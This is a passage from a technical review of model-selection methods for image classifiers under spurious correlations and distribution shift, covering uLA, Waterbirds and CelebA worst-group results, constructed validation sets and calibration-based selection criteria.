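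The biased predictions also change how the final model trains. Let $\hat p(y\mid b)$ be the estimated share of label $y$ among training images that the biased model assigns to $b$. During training, Tsirigotis and colleagues add $\eta\log\hat p(y\mid b)$ to the final model's raw score for class $y$, where $\eta$ sets the strength of the adjustment. If 95% of the images assigned to "waterbird" are waterbirds and $\eta$ is 1, the adjustment lowers the landbird score on those images by 3.0 and the waterbird score by 0.05. To classify a landbird over water correctly, the network has to offset this difference with other evidence, such as the bird itself. They remove the adjustment at prediction time. They call the whole method uLA, for unsupervised logit adjustment.

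Two assumptions connect the score to accuracy after deployment. Let $z$ be the value of the spurious feature:

$$p_{\text{test}}(y,z)\ \text{is the same for every pair of an observed } y \text{ and an observed } z,$$

$$p_{\text{test}}(x\mid y,z) = p_{\text{data}}(x\mid y,z) .$$

The first condition makes all groups equally common in the test data, including any missing from the training data. The second requires the images within a group to look the same in both distributions. Together they make test accuracy equal to group-balanced accuracy. The score also relies on the biased prediction $b$ being a good substitute for $z$, which depends on how the biased model turned out.

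### A worked example

Suppose a validation set has 1,000 images from two equally common classes, and the biased model's prediction agrees with the label on 900 of them. Each candidate model is equally accurate on both classes among the images where the biased model agrees with the label, and also among those where it disagrees.

| | Images | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label and biased prediction agree | 900 | 99% | 94% |
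| Label and biased prediction disagree | 100 | 50% | 80% |
| Plain accuracy | 1,000 | 94.1% | 92.6% |
| Average over the four cells | | 74.5% | 87.0% |
| Lowest cell | | 50% | 80% |

Plain accuracy selects A, while both versions of the criterion select B. Whether B is better depends on the first assumption. If the disagreeing images are the minority, B is better only when they make up more than 14.3% of deployment data, so A is the better choice for a developer who expects their share to stay at the validation set's 10%.

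The criterion also needs enough disagreeing images. If the candidates' errors are independent, the standard error of the 12.5-point difference between A and B is about 3 points with 100 disagreeing images. A validation set of 100 images would have only ten, which would raise the standard error to about 10 points.

### When the biased model makes no errors, or the wrong ones

Now suppose the biased model classifies all 1,000 images correctly. Both disagreeing cells are empty, so their accuracies are undefined. If the developer leaves out these cells, the agreeing cells contain the whole validation set, and the scores are 94.1% for A and 92.6% for B. The criterion then reduces to plain accuracy and selects A.

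Tsirigotis and colleagues use a linear classifier on frozen features partly to avoid this, since a network trained end to end on the labels may fit the training set completely. They compared the two kinds of biased model on corrupted CIFAR-10, where each of the ten classes usually has its own type of image corruption but 1% of training images have a different one. They ran a hyperparameter search with each biased model, then correlated the criterion with group-balanced test accuracy across the trials. The correlation was 0.82 with the linear classifier (95% confidence interval 0.72 to 0.89) and 0.69 with the end-to-end network (0.59 to 0.77), so the intervals overlap slightly. By the conversion used for accuracy on the line, the criterion would order about 81% of pairs correctly with the linear classifier and 74% with the network.

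A biased model that classifies some minority images correctly does little harm. If it gets half of the 100 minority images in the example right, those images move to the agreeing cells, and B still leads by 86.6% to 73.2%. Mistakes on majority images are more damaging because they add majority images to the disagreeing cells. If every minority image is still in those cells, and each candidate is as accurate on the majority images the biased model gets wrong as on those it gets right, B leads as long as minority images make up more than 29% of the disagreeing cells.

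Real error sets can come close to that limit. Giannone, Havrylov and colleagues (2022), in *Just Mix Once*, counted an ERM model's errors on the Waterbirds training set, which has 240 minority images. After 20 epochs the model misclassified 107 minority and 290 majority images, so 27% of its errors were minority images. After 60 epochs the share was 46%. Both figures are far above the minority's 5% share of the training set, but most of the errors were still hard majority images.

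Any method that infers groups from a biased model's errors assumes that the model relies on the spurious feature. Arefin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) warn in *Unsupervised Concept Discovery Mitigates Spurious Correlations* that such methods could be harmful when it doesn't. The disagreeing cells would then contain the hardest images, and the criterion would reward accuracy on those.

Tuning the biased model creates another risk, because the criterion score depends on the biased model as well as on the candidate. Tsirigotis and colleagues tune the biased model's training length together with the final model's hyperparameters and take the combination with the highest score. In the example, the error-free biased model gives a top score of 94.1%, while the useful one gives 87.0%, so the search would keep the useless one. This probably did not happen on Waterbirds or CelebA, where the selected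 training length was the shortest available for the linear classifier.

### Results on CelebA and Waterbirds

On corrupted CIFAR-10 with a 1% minority, uLA reached 62.5% group-balanced accuracy, compared with 25.8% for ERM and 38.3% for group DRO. Replacing MoCo-v2 pretraining with Barlow Twins, another self-supervised method, lowered uLA's accuracy to 50.1%.

The next table shows worst-group accuracy on CelebA and Waterbirds. *Just Train Twice* (2021) introduced JTT, which trains an ERM model briefly and then trains again with extra weight on the images that model misclassified. LC is an earlier version of logit adjustment that trains the biased and final models together.

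| Method | Group labels in training | Group labels in validation | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | no | no | 72.6% | 47.2% |
| uLA | no | no | 86.1 ± 1.5% | 86.5 ± 3.7% |
| ERM | no | yes | 86.7% | 77.8% |
| JTT | no | yes | 86.0% | 81.1% |
| LC | no | yes | 90.5 ± 1.1% | 88.1 ± 0.8% |
| Group DRO | yes | yes | 91.4% | 88.9% |

On CelebA, uLA beat ERM by 39.3 points in worst-group accuracy without any group labels and came within 2.4 points of group DRO, but it lost 1.7 points of average accuracy. On Waterbirds, it gained 13.5 points in worst-group accuracy and lost 5.8 points in average accuracy.

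The two ERM rows show how much model selection alone can matter. With the same training loss, using group labels to select the model raised ERM's worst-group accuracy by 30.6 points on CelebA and 14.1 on Waterbirds. The results come from different papers, so other details of the setup may differ too. On Waterbirds, uLA did no better than ERM selected with group labels.

These figures don't show how much of uLA's gain comes from its selection rule, because uLA also changes the loss and, on CelebA, the pretraining. Arefin and colleagues make a cleaner comparison, applying three stopping rules to a single training method, CoBalT. CoBalT divides images into regions, clusters the regions into recurring "concepts" such as water or trees, and trains more often on rare pairs of concept and class. Each pair of class and concept also defines a validation group.

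| Rule for choosing CoBalT's stopping point | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Worst group, human labels | 90.6 ± 0.7% | 88.0 ± 2.5% |
| Worst group, inferred from concepts | 89.0 ± 1.6% | 89.2 ± 1.2% |
| Average accuracy | 90.6 ± 0.7% | 81.1 ± 2.7% |

On CelebA, selecting models with the inferred groups worked as well as using human labels and beat selecting by average accuracy by 8.1 points. Selecting by average accuracy still gave a model 33 points better than ERM, so most of the gain on CelebA came from the training method. On Waterbirds, average accuracy matched human labels exactly because of how the validation set was built.

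### The Waterbirds validation set is already shifted

Sagawa and colleagues placed 95% of each kind of bird on its usual background in the Waterbirds training set, but split each kind evenly between land and water backgrounds in the validation and test sets. The resulting group counts, most of which *SwordBench* (2026) lists, are as follows.

| Group | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
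| Landbirds on land | 3,498 (73.0%) | 467 (38.9%) | 2,255 (38.9%) |
| Landbirds on water | 184 (3.8%) | 466 (38.9%) | 2,255 (38.9%) |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 (22.0%) | 133 (11.1%) | 642 (11.1%) |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 (1.2%) | 133 (11.1%) | 642 (11.1%) |

Each class in the validation set is split evenly between its two groups, but the four groups are not equal in size because there are 3.5 times as many landbirds as waterbirds. The two minority groups make up 5% of the training set and 50% of the validation set, so plain validation accuracy measures performance on a shifted distribution. If candidates A and B kept their group accuracies from the worked example, they would score 74.5% and 87.0% here, and plain accuracy would correctly select B without group labels.

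Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that a typical application would not have such a validation set. They built it to measure accuracy on the rare groups more precisely and to compare training methods under stable hyperparameters. A random split of the training distribution would contain about 14 waterbirds on land instead of 133. If accuracy on that group were 80%, its standard error would be 10.7 percentage points instead of 3.5. Sagawa and colleagues expected tuning on worst-group accuracy to be harder and noisier with a random split.

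*Agree to Disagree* (2022), which trains pairs of models to disagree on out-of-distribution data, chooses hyperparameters by average accuracy on the Waterbirds validation split because that split has the same distribution as the test set. That is oracle selection by the definition used here. uLA and other methods that use the official Waterbirds split have the same advantage on that dataset, even when they use no group labels. CelebA results are better evidence because Sagawa and colleagues used the dataset's official split and could not add images to its rare groups.

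"Average accuracy" on Waterbirds can also be weighted by either the training or the test group proportions. Sagawa and colleagues weight the test accuracies of the groups by the training proportions, which keeps the average comparable to in-distribution accuracy. Giannone and colleagues evidently do the same. For JTT, they report group accuracies of 94.3%, 86.7%, 87.5% and 91.6% and an average of 93.3%, which matches the training proportions. The test proportions would give 90.3%.

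This matters for Giannone and colleagues' claim that their method, JM1, can work without group annotations. JM1 blends images that an early model misclassified with other images of the same class. They tried ten training lengths for the early model and selected the final model by average accuracy. That model had 82.6% worst-group accuracy, compared with 87.5% when they selected on worst-group accuracy. If they used the reweighted average, they needed group labels for the validation images. If they used the raw average, they selected on a shifted score. Either way, the result doesn't show what a developer could achieve with an ordinary validation set and no group labels.

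### Missing combinations in sMPI3D

In sMPI3D, the robot-arm benchmark of Tsirigotis and colleagues, the task is to recognise an object's shape. There are six shapes and six colours, but each shape appears in only two, three, four or five of the colours in the training and validation sets. The test set covers all 36 combinations of shape and colour equally.

| Colours per shape | Share of combinations seen | ERM | Group DRO | JTT | LC | uLA |
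|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33.3% | 31.9% | 31.2% | 31.9% | 31.3% | 59.6% |
| 3 | 50.0% | 47.7% | 46.0% | 48.9% | 45.0% | 80.5% |
| 4 | 66.7% | 71.9% | 69.7% | 67.8% | 61.7% | 91.1% |
| 5 | 83.3% | 83.1% | 82.2% | 83.3% | 94.6% | 98.1% |

A model that is always right on the seen combinations and always wrong on the others scores exactly the share in the second column. ERM, group DRO and JTT stayed close to that score. Tsirigotis and colleagues say LC did too, but with five colours per shape it scored 94.6%, which requires at least 68% accuracy on the unseen combinations. The corresponding minimum for uLA is 39% with two colours per shape, 61% with three, 73% with four and 88% with five.

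The selection rule can't explain this gain, because the validation set has no images of the missing combinations, however the developer divides it into cells. True group labels wouldn't help either, which is why Tsirigotis and colleagues consider the comparison fair to all methods.

They credit the improvement to pretraining. In their ablation, which used group labels for model selection, uLA did much worse on sMPI3D than a version trained with the true colours, so the biased model had not recovered the colours well. With three colours per shape, a linear classifier on the pretrained features, without any logit adjustment, scored 66.1% on the test combinations, compared with 47.7% for ERM. That difference is more than half of uLA's gain over ERM.

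The pretraining may also have suited this particular task. Its image alterations included random colour changes and conversion to greyscale, which encourage features that stay the same when colour changes. Tsirigotis and colleagues found that a linear classifier could still identify the colour from the features 99.9% of the time in distribution, but colour could still have been a weaker cue than before. A developer who didn't know which feature was spurious might not get the same benefit from these alterations on another task.

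The result does show a large gain over ERM without any shifted data, since the pretraining used only source images. The gain came from a better training method, and ordinary model selection was enough to preserve it.

### Simpler rules without group labels

In *Boosting subgroup performance without any group annotations*, Bardenhagen, Tifrea and Yang (2021) describe an earlier rule that needs no self-supervised pretraining. They train a biased model for one epoch and choose its other hyperparameters by average validation accuracy. After so little training, high average accuracy tends to come from the spurious feature, so this choice makes the model more biased. They assign the validation images it misclassifies to the minority group, then select the final model by worst-group accuracy on these inferred groups. To reduce noise, they repeat the assignment with several biased models and average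 the scores.

*Boosting Worst-Group Accuracy Without Group Annotations*, a workshop paper, reports in its abstract that the procedure recovers the worst-group performance of methods that use true group labels. Tsirigotis and colleagues list figures that support this claim better on CelebA than on Waterbirds. The procedure scored 78.9% on CelebA, close to JTT's 81.1%. On Waterbirds it scored 78.5%, 7.5 points below JTT and 5.9 above ERM.

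Developers always have class labels, so they could also select models by class accuracy. Worst-class accuracy, the accuracy on the class where a candidate does worst, can reveal a weak group that makes up a large part of its class. *Bias Amplification Enhances Minority Group Performance* (2023) proposes a related rule that stops training where ClassDiff, the average difference in validation accuracy between pairs of classes, is smallest. The study reports little or no loss in worst-group accuracy compared with using group labels.

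The argument for ClassDiff is that group accuracies can be similar only if class accuracies are similar. Each class accuracy is a weighted average of the accuracies of its groups, so if all groups are within three points of each other, all classes are too. But similar class accuracies do not guarantee similar group accuracies. In the worked example, A has 94.1% accuracy in each class and B has 92.6%, so ClassDiff is zero for both, although A's groups differ by 49 points and B's by 14. Worst-class accuracy selects A. ClassDiff and worst-class accuracy can both fail when the spurious feature harms every class equally. Both also have an advantage on the Waterbirds validation set, because the minority background gets half the weight in each class accuracy.

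Balancing the classes can also help in training. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group* (2023) compares label-free methods with deep feature reweighting, which retrains a network's last layer on group-balanced data. On average over four datasets, retraining on class-balanced data achieved 94% of deep feature reweighting's worst-group accuracy, compared with 76% without class balancing.

Another option is to avoid hyperparameter selection. MaskTune trains an ERM model, masks the image regions that most influenced its predictions, and trains further on the masked images. Tsirigotis and colleagues describe MaskTune as using no validation procedure. MaskTune scored 86.4% on Waterbirds, within error of uLA, and 78.0% on CelebA, 8.5 points below uLA.

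### Robust methods that depend on labelled validation groups

Many methods that train without group labels still use them to choose hyperparameters or stopping points. Arefin and colleagues report how other methods performed on CelebA when they used average validation accuracy instead, taking the baseline figures from the MaskTune paper. In the next table, the ERM figure with group labels comes from Tsirigotis and colleagues, and the corresponding CVaR DRO figure comes from Giannone and colleagues. CVaR DRO minimises the loss on the hardest fraction of the training examples. LfF trains two networks together and, when training the second, gives more weight to examples that are hard for the first.

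| Method | CelebA worst group, selected with group labels | CelebA worst group, selected without |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 77.8% | 47.7% |
| CVaR DRO | 64.4% | 36.1% |
| LfF | 77.2% | 24.4% |
| JTT | 81.5% | 40.6% |

Without group labels, all three robust methods fell below ERM. JTT lost 40.9 points and LfF lost 52.8. Some methods did less badly. DivDis, which trains several classifiers to disagree, scored 55.0%, and MaskTune stayed at 78.0%.

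There is some reason to doubt the details of this comparison. Selecting models by average accuracy should raise their average accuracy, but the averages without group labels are almost the same as those with them (85.1% in both cases for LfF, and 88.0% and 88.1% for JTT). The average column may come from models selected with group labels. If so, the worst-group column could still be correct, but the two columns would describe different models.

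This dependence is common in published comparisons. In the main results of Arefin and colleagues, 12 of the 15 robust methods compared with their own used group labels for validation, and seven of those 12 did not use the labels for training. Methods that use group labels only for validation are easy to mistake for label-free ones. In their results table, Giannone and colleagues mark JTT and JM1 as using no group labels, although they explain in the text that both were selected on an annotated validation set.

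The practice has continued, for example in the 2025 study of hierarchical ambiguity sets. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) separates methods that train with group labels from those that don't, and marks tuning and early stopping with group labels with a separate symbol, so readers can see which methods depend on them. Two papers are too few to show how common the practice is across the field.

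A small number of group labels may be enough for model selection. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group* also proposes SELF, a method that uses a group-labelled validation set to select models. The paper reports that SELF still works well with 1% of those labels. On Waterbirds, 1% of the validation set would be about 12 images, of which one or two would be waterbirds on land. Worst-group accuracy is almost meaningless with so few images, so if SELF still works well, its results probably don't depend much on which hyperparameters the developer selects.

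## Building shifted validation sets from the training data

Splitting a validation set by a biased model's predictions changes how much each image counts, but it doesn't add images. Developers can create new ones by altering or mixing validation examples, or collect labelled images from outside sources. They then select the model with the highest accuracy on the new set, which works only if models rank in the same order under the constructed shift as under the real one.

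### Altering the validation images

*Crafting Distribution Shifts for Validation and Training in Single Source Domain Generalization* (Efthymiadis, Tolias and Chum, 2024) considers a developer who has one source domain, such as photographs, and wants a classifier that also works on paintings, cartoons and sketches. Leave-one-domain-out validation is impossible with a single domain, so the paper uses ImgAug, a software library with 76 image transformations in ten groups: arithmetic, artistic, blur, colour, contrast, convolutional, edges, geometric, segmentation and weather.

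Each validation image $x_i$ gets ten altered copies that keep its label $y_i$. For copy $k$, the developer applies a transformation $t_{ik}$ drawn at random from group $k$. The score of a candidate $f$ is its accuracy on all the copies of the $n$ images:

$$\frac{1}{10n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{10}\mathbf{1}\{f(t_{ik}(x_i))=y_i\} .$$

Efthymiadis and colleagues create this set once and use it for every candidate model. It is ten times the size of the original, but size doesn't explain its advantage. On PACS, a version with one altered copy per image still predicted test accuracy much better than the unaltered images did.

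The transformations used for validation have to differ from those used in training. A model trained on blurred images will probably do well on blurred validation images even if it can't handle any other change. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) reports that networks trained on some artificial corruptions were mostly robust only to those corruptions.

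For candidates that train on altered images, Efthymiadis and colleagues therefore use half the groups for training and the other half for validation. They swap the halves, train again and average the two validation scores. After choosing the settings, they train the final model with all ten groups. Without this split, the validation scores of these candidates were too high. The scores of ACVC, a published method, were also too high, and they suspect this is because it trains on some of the transformations in their validation set.

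### Results against ordinary validation and ERM

Most candidates in the main experiment learn from edge maps as well as images. An edge map is a black-and-white outline of the objects in an image, without their texture. Some candidates also train on altered images, and one is plain ERM. Efthymiadis and colleagues use each validation set to choose both the variant and the learning rate. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

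| Dataset and network | ERM | Chosen on ordinary validation set | Chosen on altered validation set | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS, ResNet-18 | 38.9 | 51.8 | 65.9 | 66.2 |
| PACS, vision transformer | – | 68.7 | 74.5 | 75.7 |
| Mini-DomainNet, ResNet-18 | 47.6 | 53.0 | 57.4 | 57.9 |
| Mini-DomainNet, AlexNet | 39.8 | 39.8 | 48.9 | 49.1 |
| NICO++, ResNet-18 | 23.8 | 26.9 | 29.1 | 29.1 |
| Digits, LeNet | 52.0 | 72.5 | 82.6 | 83.8 |
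| Camelyon17, ResNet-50 | 78.7 | 78.7 | 93.6 | 94.5 |

Selecting with the altered set gave better results than ordinary validation every time, on average by 8.6 points, or 15.4% in relative terms. The results came within about a point of oracle selection.

The gain over ERM comes partly from the training methods. On PACS with ResNet-18, the model chosen on the ordinary set already beat ERM by about 13 points, and choosing on the altered set added another 14. On Camelyon17 and on Mini-DomainNet with AlexNet, the model chosen on the ordinary set was ERM itself, so a developer would have gained nothing from the other candidates.

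Some of the ERM figures are uncertain. The Digits and PACS figures come from earlier papers. For Camelyon17, Efthymiadis and colleagues also quote a published ERM accuracy of 86.4%, which would halve the gain. On NICO++, their text implies a final accuracy of about 27.3% rather than 29.1%.

They also compared ERM and their main variant with four published methods on PACS and Mini-DomainNet. Across these six candidates, they describe the correlation with test accuracy as weakly negative for the ordinary validation set and strongly positive for the altered one. Six candidates are too few to measure a correlation precisely, but selecting on the altered set raised test accuracy substantially, by 22.2 points on PACS and 7.3 on Mini-DomainNet.

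The altered set helped much less with ordinary hyperparameters. Across 21 combinations of dataset, network and variant, using it to tune the learning rate gained 0.7 points on average, and six combinations did slightly worse. Using it to tune the weight on the edge-map loss gained 3.4 points on average, although two thirds of the total gain came from PACS with ResNet-18. A poor learning rate tends to lower accuracy on ordinary images too, whereas the edge maps matter mainly under shift.

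### Mixing examples of the same class

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Optimization and Model Selection for Domain Generalization*, make each new validation example from two existing ones with the same label:

$$\tilde x = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde y = y_i = y_j .$$

The developer blends two examples from the same class, weighting them by a random number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. The blend keeps that class as its label, so the developer can compute accuracy as usual. The new validation set is the same size as the ordinary one.

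Lu and colleagues argue that their blends cover the target distribution if it is a mixture of the source distributions. But mixing distributions is different from mixing examples. A mixture of two people's recordings contains recordings from each person, whereas a blend averages two recordings into a signal that neither person produced.

Blends can also be easier to classify than the originals. In the simple two-class model behind the accuracy line, averaging two examples of a class leaves the class mean unchanged but reduces the spread. If $s$ is a linear classifier's probit-transformed in-distribution accuracy, its accuracy on blends with a given $\lambda$ is

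$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{\sqrt{\lambda^2+(1-\lambda)^2}}\right).$$

This increases with $s$ for every $\lambda$, so blends rank linear classifiers exactly as ordinary validation does. The three invented classifiers that scored 84.1%, 96.3% and 98.7% in distribution would score 92.1%, 99.4% and 99.9% on equal blends. The last would still rank first, although it was the worst under shift. Neural networks aren't linear, so blends may be more informative about them, but the derivation gives no reason to expect blends to protect against a spurious correlation.

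Lu and colleagues mainly tested their approach on wearable-sensor recordings of activities such as walking and cycling, with different people in the source and target domains. They used blends to select the model and to balance the losses during training.

| Dataset | ERM | DANN | DANN with blends | CORAL | CORAL with blends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSADS (sensors) | 82.6% | 82.6% | 89.7% | 86.6% | 90.0% |
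| USC-HAD (sensors) | 72.1% | 71.2% | 74.9% | 71.5% | 75.4% |
| PAMAP2 (sensors) | 72.0% | 74.7% | 80.4% | 78.4% | 78.7% |
| PACS (images) | 80.8% | 82.1% | 83.0% | 82.0% | – |

With blends, DANN beat ERM by 2.8 to 8.4 points on the sensor data and by 2.2 on PACS. These figures combine the effects of using blends for training and for selection. When Lu and colleagues tested the two uses separately on DANN, each helped on average but slightly reduced accuracy on some tasks. They also say blends may not represent a target far from the sources.

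### Retrieving labelled images from the web

Some developers have too few labelled images to set any aside for validation. Wang, Liu and Kong (2025), in *Enabling Validation for Robust Few-Shot Recognition*, study this problem by fine-tuning CLIP, a network pretrained to match images with text, on 16 labelled images for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. For validation, they retrieve about 50 more images per class from LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images, by searching the captions for the class name. Some of the resulting labels are wrong. For example, a search for "lemon" found a yellow umbrella.

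Neither the training images nor the retrieved images are enough to choose a checkpoint. Accuracy on the training images keeps rising, so it selects the last epoch, after the model has overfitted. Accuracy on the retrieved images falls as CLIP adapts to the training images, so it selects the model without any fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues therefore combine the two accuracies. Let $\Delta_{\text{train}}$ be a checkpoint's training accuracy minus the lowest training accuracy of any checkpoint, and $\Delta_{\text{ret}}$ the same difference for retrieved images. The score, which they call gF1, is the harmonic mean

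$$\text{gF1} = \frac{2\,\Delta_{\text{train}}\,\Delta_{\text{ret}}}{\Delta_{\text{train}}+\Delta_{\text{ret}}} .$$

The harmonic mean is high only when both differences are fairly large, as an invented example shows.

| Checkpoint | Training accuracy | Retrieved accuracy | Arithmetic mean | gF1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 70% | 48% | 59.0 | 0 |
| Early | 85% | 46% | 65.5 | 10.4 |
| Late | 95% | 41% | 68.0 | 5.4 |
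| Last | 99% | 38% | 68.5 | 0 |

The arithmetic mean selects the last checkpoint because training accuracy rises faster than retrieved accuracy falls, while the gF1 score selects the early one. The gF1 score is zero for the checkpoint with the lowest training accuracy and for the one with the lowest retrieved accuracy, so in a run like this it can never select the first or last checkpoint, even when one of them is the best.

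On the ImageNet benchmark, fine-tuning with the usual ERM loss and keeping the last checkpoint gave 72.3% in-distribution accuracy and an average of 59.3% on four shifted test sets. With gF1, the same training run gave 72.6% and 60.9%. Tuning on the in-distribution test set gave 72.8% and 60.7%. The retrieved images therefore largely made up for the missing in-distribution validation set, but on the shifted test sets they were only 0.2 points better than tuning on in-distribution data.

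The benefit depends on the dataset and the pretrained network. On two datasets where the shifted images show different subtypes of each class, such as other breeds of an animal, selecting by gF1 did up to 0.2 points worse than using the last checkpoint. With DINOv2, a vision network that starts here with an untrained classifier, selecting by retrieved accuracy alone gave 59.9% under shift, compared with 58.5% for gF1. An untrained classifier has to learn the classes first, which probably explains why retrieved accuracy alone didn't select the starting model.

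Wang and colleagues also use gF1 to decide how many layers to fine-tune, and they train on other retrieved images. The full method reached 64.2% under shift, 4.9 points above ordinary fine-tuning. But retrieval may not work for specialised subjects. For a satellite dataset, they could reserve only ten images per class for validation.

### When artificial and real shifts rank models alike

As with accuracy on the line, a candidate's accuracy on the constructed set can be very different from its accuracy after deployment, as long as the candidates rank in much the same order by both measures.

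Changes in image style are a plausible case. A model that relies on fur texture will do badly on both blurred photos and sketches, because the texture is missing from both. A model that relies on shape should do better on both. This may be why the altered images worked so well on PACS, even though none of them is a real sketch. Image corruption is also plausible, since artificial blur resembles the blur from a badly focused camera.

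*Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) found that some selections of artificial corruptions predicted robustness to natural corruptions much better than others did. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* reports that robustness to artificial corruptions did not lead to robustness to real shifts.

The assumption fails when the real shift pairs classes with each other's backgrounds. A blurred picture of a zebra on sand still shows a zebra on sand. In the group-weight formula, such a transformation can change a model's accuracy $a_g$ on the groups already present, but the share $p_g$ of zebras in bamboo forests remains zero.

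Validating on altered images can even lead to a worse choice of model than ordinary validation. Suppose 80% of validation images have their class's usual background and 20% have a neutral one. One model classifies by the background whenever it recognises one, and another classifies by the object. If the alterations make small objects harder to recognise but leave the background clear, they can favour the model that relies on the background.

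| | Background model | Object model |
|---|---|---|
| Usual background, original / altered | 99% / 97% | 95% / 80% |
| Neutral background, original / altered | 60% / 45% | 93% / 78% |
| Ordinary validation score | 91.2% | 94.6% |
| Altered validation score | 86.6% | 79.6% |
| Other classes' backgrounds | 5% | 90% |

The altered validation set selects the background model, which fails under systematic shift, even though ordinary validation selects the object model. *Rethinking Data Augmentation under Covariate Shift* (2026) similarly warns that using a validation set to guide augmentation and reweighting during training may amplify spurious patterns if the set doesn't represent the target.

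NICO++ doesn't settle the question, even though its domains are natural settings such as grass and water, because Efthymiadis and colleagues train on one setting at a time. The setting therefore can't distinguish one class from another during training.

### What the developer must know

A generic transformation can break a spurious correlation if it happens to change the spurious feature. If each digit has its own colour in the training set, randomly changing the hue can produce images the set lacks, such as a red 4. But changing the hue won't move a zebra from sand to a forest. A developer who knows that the backgrounds are the problem could cut out the animals and paste them onto other classes' backgrounds, or at least onto new ones. This requires knowing which part of the image should not affect the label, as did the unseen backgrounds in the experiments of Ahmed and colleagues.

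Developers also have to know which changes preserve the label and how large those changes are likely to be. For example, a photograph of a dog can be turned upside down without changing its label, but a 6 becomes a 9. For clinical records, *Intervention Efficiency and Perturbation Validation Framework* (Zhang, Tran and Weng, 2025) adds random noise to numbers and occasionally changes categories. It scores each model on many altered copies of the validation set and can use the 25th percentile of the model's scores, which favours models that rarely do badly. But the user has to decide how much noise to add and how often to change a category. Too little noise makes the result almost the same as ordinary validation, and too much may favour a model that ignores useful measurements.

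A long list of transformations reduces the need to guess the shift, but developers still have to judge which changes matter. Giving ten groups equal weight treats weather and artistic effects as equally important. *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?* (2026) argues that synthetic data can't improve generalisation to a target unless their source contains additional information about that target, and that developers can't reliably verify a benefit without target validation data.

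### Overfitting to the constructed set

Training on the validation transformations is the most direct way to overfit to a constructed set, and separating the groups may not completely prevent overfitting. One of the ten groups used by Efthymiadis and colleagues contains edge transformations, and many of their candidates train on edge maps. The altered set could therefore favour those candidates for the same reason it apparently overrated ACVC. This did little harm on PACS, where the sketches also consist mostly of outlines, but it could mislead a developer whose target images don't resemble edge maps.

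Even when training never uses the transformations, the model that scores highest among many candidates may do so by chance. Altered copies reduce this risk less than their number suggests, because copies of one photograph show the same object in the same pose. The PACS validation set has about 167 photographs, which become 1,670 altered images. For a model with 80% accuracy, the standard error would be 1.0 percentage point if all the copies were independent, but 3.1 points if the model always classified the copies of each photograph all correctly or all incorrectly.

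Developers can check for both problems by keeping some photographs and one group of transformations out of training and selection, then testing the chosen model on them once. Much lower accuracy than on similarly difficult transformations would suggest overfitting. A good result would show only that the model handles another artificial change, because the held-out photographs still have the backgrounds typical of their classes.

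## Using calibration, feature stability or geometry instead of accuracy

Instead of constructing a validation set, developers can keep the ordinary validation images from the source domains and score models by something other than accuracy. Researchers have tried scores based on the quality of a model's predicted probabilities, how much its features differ between source domains, and how its features arrange the images of each class. The impossibility proposition applies to all such scores because they use only source data, but they could still work on some shifts where accuracy fails.

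### Calibration in several domains

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Among the images it labels with 80% confidence, for example, 80% of the labels should be correct. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). The developer sorts $n$ predictions into bins $B_b$ by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, weighted by bin size:

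$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{|B_b|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_b)-\text{conf}(B_b)\big| .$$

If half the predictions have 90% confidence and are right 80% of the time, and the other half have 60% confidence and are right 60% of the time, the ECE is 5 percentage points.

Yoav Wald and colleagues connected calibration to robustness in 2021. Take a label $Y$ that is 0 or 1, and let $f(X)$ be the predicted probability that it is 1. The model is calibrated in domain $e$ if

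$$\mathbb{E}_e[\,Y \mid f(X)=v\,] = v \quad \text{for every prediction } v .$$

If a model is calibrated in every source domain, its 80% predictions are right 80% of the time in each of them. This is a form of the invariance that invariant risk minimization (IRM) is designed to find. A model that relies on a spurious feature usually won't be calibrated in every domain, because the feature's link with the label changes between domains.

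DomainBed's Coloured MNIST shows how this could help when the reversed domain is the target. The table compares three idealised models, each with a single confidence level. The colour-only model is right 90% of the time in one source domain and 80% in the other.

| Model | Confidence | Source accuracy | Calibration gap in each source domain | Target accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 85% | 85% | 5 points | 10% |
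| Shape only | 75% | 75% | 0 | 75% |
| Constant guess | 50% | 50% | 0 | 50% |

Calibration correctly penalises the colour model, which accuracy favours. But calibration can't distinguish the shape model from a constant guess, so a selection rule also needs some measure of accuracy.

The source domains must also differ in how the spurious feature relates to the label. If colour agreed with the label 90% of the time in both source domains, a model that predicted from colour with 90% confidence would be perfectly calibrated on all the source data and still have 10% accuracy on the target. Calibration in the source domains carries over to a new domain only if the relation between predictions and labels also holds there, which source data can't confirm.

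*Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (2024) proves a related result for multicalibration, which requires a predictor to stay calibrated under every reweighting of the source data in a chosen family. If certain features $\Phi$ have the same joint distribution with the label in a set of domains, then a predictor that is multicalibrated for reweightings that preserve this distribution is also an invariant predictor across those domains. The result covers more than a few named source domains, but the developer has to choose a family of reweightings that includes the future shifts.

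### Ranking the near-best checkpoints by reliability

According to Liu and colleagues, Wald and colleagues also proposed selecting the model with the lowest mean expected calibration error (ECE) over the source domains, among those above a threshold of source accuracy. In their experiments, Wald and colleagues recalibrated the candidates before choosing. Liu and colleagues apply the same principle to the saved checkpoints of one training run, without recalibrating them.

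1. Compute each checkpoint's validation accuracy in every source domain and take the plain average.
2. Keep the checkpoints within 0.5 percentage points of the best average.
3. For each remaining checkpoint, compute the negative log-likelihood (NLL) and the class-wise calibration error. NLL is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the correct label. Class-wise calibration error checks the predicted probability of every class, where ECE checks only the top prediction.
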